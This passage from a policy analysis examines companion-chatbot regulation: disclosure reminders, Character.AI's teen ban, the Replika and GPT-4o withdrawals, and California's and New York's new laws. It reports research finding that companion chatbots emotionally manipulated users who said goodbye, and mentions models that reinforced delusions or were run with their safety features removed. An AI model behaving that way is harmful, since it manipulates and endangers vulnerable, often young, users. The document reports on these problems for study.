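A permanent banner is easy to provide and never interrupts a painful conversation, but people can learn to ignore it. A pop-up is harder to ignore, which helps when someone has lost track of time. But a pop-up on a timer appears regardless of the conversation, so it can also interrupt someone who has just written that nobody would miss him.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that reminders do more harm when a user is seeking comfort for loneliness than in less emotional conversations. They want research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them. New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours, so a company can show one early, during a calm part of the conversation, but can't delay it past three hours even if the user is upset.

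Reminders could also respond to what the user writes. If a user asks whether the chatbot is real, or talks about meeting it, a plain answer gives them information when they need it. A user who has started to describe the chatbot as conscious might instead need an explanation of why it can sound conscious. Such reminders would be closer to the specific warnings that Blanchard and colleagues favour, though they may not work as well against attachment as against factual errors.

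The crisis referrals in these laws already work this way, since a sign of suicidal thoughts triggers them. False alarms will be common, but they matter little when the user only sees a helpline number.

The wording of a reminder also matters. In her interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo described New York's law as requiring a statement that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted text doesn't require those words. For somebody a chatbot has just comforted, that wording seems crueller than a statement that it isn't a person, but it also does more to contradict a belief that the chatbot has feelings. A New York State Senate bill proposes a website warning that the chatbot can foster dependency and carries a psychological risk. The strongest banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment was similar. It made people slightly less likely to return to the chatbot but didn't reduce its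 influence on them.

A bare notice takes something away from a lonely user and offers nothing in its place. The notice could also include a number to call or text to reach a person now. New York's requirement allows this, and California already requires a referral when a user mentions suicide. For users who are lonely but not suicidal, a suggestion to message a friend might be more suitable, if they have one. The extra line seems worth trying, but its benefit is untested.

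A large company could run this test without much difficulty. It could randomly show half of its New York users the bare notice and the other half the notice plus an offer of help, since both versions would comply with the law. It would survey users beforehand to identify those who were lonely, then survey them again some weeks later about how they felt and whether they had been in touch with other people. By the standard formula, about 1,600 lonely users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect on suicide attempts would take far more people.

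That trial would compare two reminders, so it couldn't show whether either is better than none. But nine more states' laws take effect in 2027, and companies could compare how lonely users in those states fare before and after the laws take effect with how similar users fare over the same period in states without such a law. The laws also require crisis procedures and protections for minors, so the cleanest comparison would come from a company that already had those and added only the reminder.

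## Closing chatbots to minors and withdrawing features people rely on

Some companies and lawmakers have gone further than reminders and removed access to a chatbot, or to the feature they considered dangerous. Character.AI, a platform for talking to user-created AI characters, closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, a model many users had grown attached to. No published study seems to have followed the people who lost access and measured whether they ended up better or worse off.

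### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI launched in 2022 and grew to more than 20 million users, many of them young, according to The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). Families then began to sue, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes a growing number of lawsuits in the year before the ban. One came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself. The two sides have since settled.

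Character.AI first tried parental controls and stricter content filters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Doctors often reduce antidepressants in steps too, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. It is unknown whether reducing chatbot use gradually helps teenagers, or whether four weeks is long enough.

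Futurism's *Scratch That* notes that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits. Character.AI said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Filters can address the more usual worry about bad replies, such as messages that encourage self-harm, but they can't stop a lonely 15-year-old from spending every evening with a character who never says anything objectionable.

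The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. PiunikaWeb reports that software looks for signs in users' behavior that they are minors, and that the company immediately moves anyone the software flags to the restricted version. Flagged adults can then prove their age with a selfie or, if that fails, an official ID. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, argues that they could easily get around its age limits by giving a false age when they signed up. The study relies partly on anecdotes. It also describes the November ban as still to come, so it can't show how well the newer checks work.

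### Why not just warn them?

The main argument for a ban is that a warning works only if the reader can weigh the risk and act on it. Adults often can't do this. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warnings didn't change adults' minds about their disputes. A 14-year-old has less experience to draw on and may be talking to a character partly because nobody else is available. Even a child who understands the warning is still exposed to the risk it describes.

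The antidepressant case is a rough precedent. Britain's regulator advised doctors against most antidepressants for depressed under-18s, and hospital admissions for self-harm didn't rise in England, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who favours restrictions. But British doctors knew which patients they were refusing a drug, and could still prescribe fluoxetine or offer therapy. Character.AI had no comparable treatment to offer, and the obvious substitute for its users was another companion chatbot.

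### Where the teenagers went

The best evidence on this comes from journalists. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives after the Character.AI ban, and small developers recruiting them there. Dennis Colley, who launched the companion site HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He said his core users were aged about 16 to 25.

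Some of these sites are plainly worse. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms, and many asked for no proof of age beyond a ticked box. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". The developer of Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but he could read all of them. Another developer, Minh Luong, let users connect AI models with their safety features removed.

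But we can't tell from the Bureau's reporting how many teenagers moved. Seewa had fewer than 400 users. Luong said his site, OpenCharacter, had about 100,000 users and that the first ones came from Character.AI communities, but he collected no data on users' ages. Other teenagers may have switched to ChatGPT, gone back to their friends or given up, and they would have had little reason to post about it.

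Character.AI is also an imperfect benchmark for safety. The Bureau describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps, including Character.AI. The chatbots responded to 37.4% of them with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A teenager who swapped one of these apps for another may have been no worse off.

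### A ban can backfire even if most teenagers quit

Suppose a share s of the teenagers stop using companion chatbots after a ban, a share q switch to another product, and the rest evade the ban and carry on as before. If the new product is k times as harmful as the old one, and all the teenagers were equally at risk, the ban does more harm than good when

k > 1 + s/q

If 60% stop and 30% switch, the new product would have to be more than three times as harmful for a ban to increase total harm. That makes a ban look fairly safe, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all teenagers face equal risk. Those who depend on a chatbot are probably the most likely both to be harmed and to look for a replacement.

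The next table uses invented numbers. The old product causes one crisis for every 1,000 casual users and 20 for every 1,000 dependent ones. After the ban, all the casual users stop, but 80% of the dependent users move to a product that is twice as harmful.

| Teenagers | Number | Crises caused before the ban | Number who switch | Crises caused after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 90,000 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
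| Dependent users | 10,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 320 |
| All | 100,000 | 290 | 8,000 | 320 |

Under the ban, 92% of the teenagers quit, but it still causes 30 more crises. Crises increase if the new product is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the old one, because the 8% who switch already accounted for most of the risk. Applying the formula to the totals would wrongly put that threshold at 12.5 times.

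So a fall in the number of teenagers using companion chatbots is weak evidence that the ban protected the teenagers who needed protecting, though a company or government would naturally report it as a success.

### Grief after the ban

Even teenagers who didn't move to another chatbot may have lost something. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the posts that followed the ban, including one from a teenager who "cried over it for days". The Conversation's article, by a researcher who studies young users, argues that the ban also ended a lot of creative and playful experiments that had little to do with dependence.

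*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. Users described comfort, recognition and practice for difficult conversations, as well as attachments that disrupted school and friendships. Platform changes and service interruptions affected how much control users felt they had, and knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent grief.

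This is a large collection, but it can't show how common grief was. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned things like attachment and distress, so contented users had little chance of being included. They also used an AI model to infer who was a teenager from clues in each post, such as a stated age or a mention of exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, and it found 74% of all the relevant posts. But the test could check only whether a post read like a teenager's, not how old the writer was.

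### Replika and GPT-4o

Adults have lost companions too. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play worldwide. Many users complained that their companions had suddenly turned cold, and moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide helplines. In March, the developer restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

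The helpline posts are evidence that the moderators were worried, but not that anyone attempted suicide. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues studied the update as a natural experiment and also ran controlled experiments. They found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that those who felt this more strongly mourned more and had a lower opinion of the new version. In further experiments, users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

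These results are good evidence that the distress was more than a show of anger aimed at the company. But they cover only people's feelings about a loss over a short period, and the company reversed the change for existing users within about two months. The results don't show whether anyone was still lonelier or more depressed a year later.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days of an outcry. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT for good. Lai (2026), in *Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest over the first removal. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and others had formed a bond with it. Taking away the choice between models helped turn individual complaints into a campaign about users' rights.

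The number of angry posts is not a reliable measure of distress, since one person may write ten of them out of annoyance about a subscription and devastated users may not post at all. Lai's study explains why people objected, but it did not measure their mental health before or after.

The size of the affected group is also easy to misjudge. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people, probably including many of those most attached to the model.

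People can also grieve for a model that was harming them. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at handling conversations about distress. Someone whose delusion GPT-4o had been reinforcing might miss it badly for a month but be much better off after six. Someone else might lose the only place where she could talk about her illness. A survey taken in the first week would record both as distressed, so it couldn't show which of them the withdrawal had harmed.

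### What California and New York now require

Lawmakers in the two states have tried to make chatbots safer for minors without shutting minors out completely. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, according to a California Legislature analysis. On 10 September 2026, he signed 13 bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, covers companion chatbots. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it.

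On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a broader law that bans twelve "unsafe" features in chatbots that minors use. The table draws on the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and on the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Products covered | Companion chatbots | Most conversational AI, except tools confined to tasks such as customer service |
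| Time limits for minors | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them | None |
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 | No use of personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours old |
| Relationships | No romantic interest, and no encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | No suggestion of a personal relationship of any kind |
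| Outside audits | Every two years, the first by 2029 | None |
| Penalties | Up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, and harmed children can sue | Up to $25,000 per violation |

Under the California statute, a company that decides a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. It must also try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed on the basis of the conversations. These requirements are less strict than the one Lecher describes, under which a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

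The legislature set time limits on chatbot use, but nobody knows how much use is safe. We can't work this out from the OpenAI and MIT trial, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. By OpenAI's figures, the average teenager on ChatGPT is already far below the limits, so the limits will mostly affect the heaviest users, as the legislature presumably intended.

Those users will find some gaps. The law doesn't specify how long a child must stop before a new session begins. The two-hour daily total applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager with accounts at three companies could talk for six hours. The law also has no explicit exception for a child who reaches the limit during a crisis. The company would still have to refer the child to a crisis service, but Morrin and colleagues' warning about ending conversations abruptly applies here too.

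California's law could also encourage companies to ban minors, though it doesn't require them to. A company that doesn't allow minors has to check ages and explain how it does so, but it is exempt from the time limits, risk assessments and audits. For a company with few young users, a ban may be the cheapest way to comply.

Companies with revenue under $500 million are also exempt from the audit requirement until 2032. This exemption would cover every developer in the Bureau's investigation, although the other rules would still apply to any of them with users in California. Those rules will be harder to enforce against one man working from a flat in Paris than against OpenAI.

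New York's law has a different weakness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, the law bans flattery without defining it, and bans emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

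Two of the bans could get in the way of protecting suicidal teenagers. If a girl mentions a suicide attempt on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information on Tuesday, although earlier attempts are among the most reliable signs of future risk. If she only hints at despair, a cautious company might not let its chatbot ask whether she is thinking of killing herself, even though a court might well allow the question as a response to what she had written. California avoids the first problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

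The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that an earlier version of the bill would in effect ban minors from useful educational and research tools. The Business Council represents companies that would have to comply, but the law's definition does cover much more than companion chatbots.

### Adults who look like minors

An age limit also affects adults, because a company has to check their age. New York's law requires a company to use a more reliable method than taking the user's word before it provides any of the twelve features. The company must offer at least one method that needs no government ID or lets the user stay anonymous, and it must delete the information it collects for the check. Until adults pass, the chatbot can't remember problems they mentioned the day before or talk to them as a human character.

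California lets companies rely on an age signal from the user's device or app store. A company can instead apply the child protections to everybody. This avoids checking ages, but adults also get the time limits until the company actually knows they aren't children.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the technology policy think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) accepts that recent suicides show a need for regulation but argues against age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits. Ambrose instead proposes a "child flag" that a parent would switch on once, when setting up a child's device, and that apps would have to check for. Adults would not need to do anything, so few would lose access by mistake.

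A flag protects only children whose parents set it. Parents who worry about chatbots are more likely to set it than parents who have never heard of Character.AI, whose children may be at greater risk. Checking every user's age protects more of these children but inconveniences more adults.

Most adults who are mistaken for minors only have to take a selfie and lose a few minutes. The mistake could be much worse for someone who relies on a companion chatbot, has no ID and is afraid to send a photograph to a stranger. Character.AI moves flagged users to the restricted version before they can prove their age, so this person would lose the companion until they could do so.

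### How to find out who is right

Most of these disagreements are about measurable facts. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends reviewing the effects of chatbot laws once they are in force, and the table suggests what such a review could examine.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Restrictions protect minors | Self-harm, sleep and loneliness in 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, before and after a ban |
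| Users move to less safe products | An anonymous survey asking teenagers which chatbots they used before and after, with safety tests of each one |
| Users lose support they valued | Surveys of the same users before a withdrawal, a week after it and six months after it |
| Minors evade age checks | The share of teenagers in an independent survey who still use a closed service |
| Companies class adults as minors | Independent age checks on a random sample of the accounts labelled as minors' |

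Appeals wouldn't be enough for the last of these, because adults who give up without appealing would look like correctly identified children.

Comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds is promising because the two groups are similar in most ways, but only the younger group lost access to Character.AI. Eighteen-year-olds are more likely to have left school or home, so researchers should compare how much each group changed from before the ban to after it, not just how the groups differ afterward. They should also limit the comparison to people who had used Character.AI, since including non-users would dilute the effect.

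A company that withdraws a feature could learn more by doing it in stages. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February. It could have retired the model for a random half of the model's remaining users first and surveyed both halves a month later, including people who had stopped using ChatGPT. Waiting to retire it for the second half would also have left time to offer help if the first half did badly.

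Researchers could also compare teenagers in New York and California during the first six months of 2027, when New York's restrictions will apply but California's main ones won't yet. This comparison won't work if companies apply New York's rules to the whole country.

Both states will also collect complaints, but not in a way that helps much with this. New York's attorney general must run a complaints website under the same law that imposes the restrictions, and California's has until January 2028 to set one up, six months after the time limits begin. So neither state is likely to have a count from before its restrictions to compare with later ones. The complaints will also be about what chatbots do to children. A teenager whose problem is that he lost access to a chatbot, or that he now uses a worse one his parents don't know about, is unlikely to file one.
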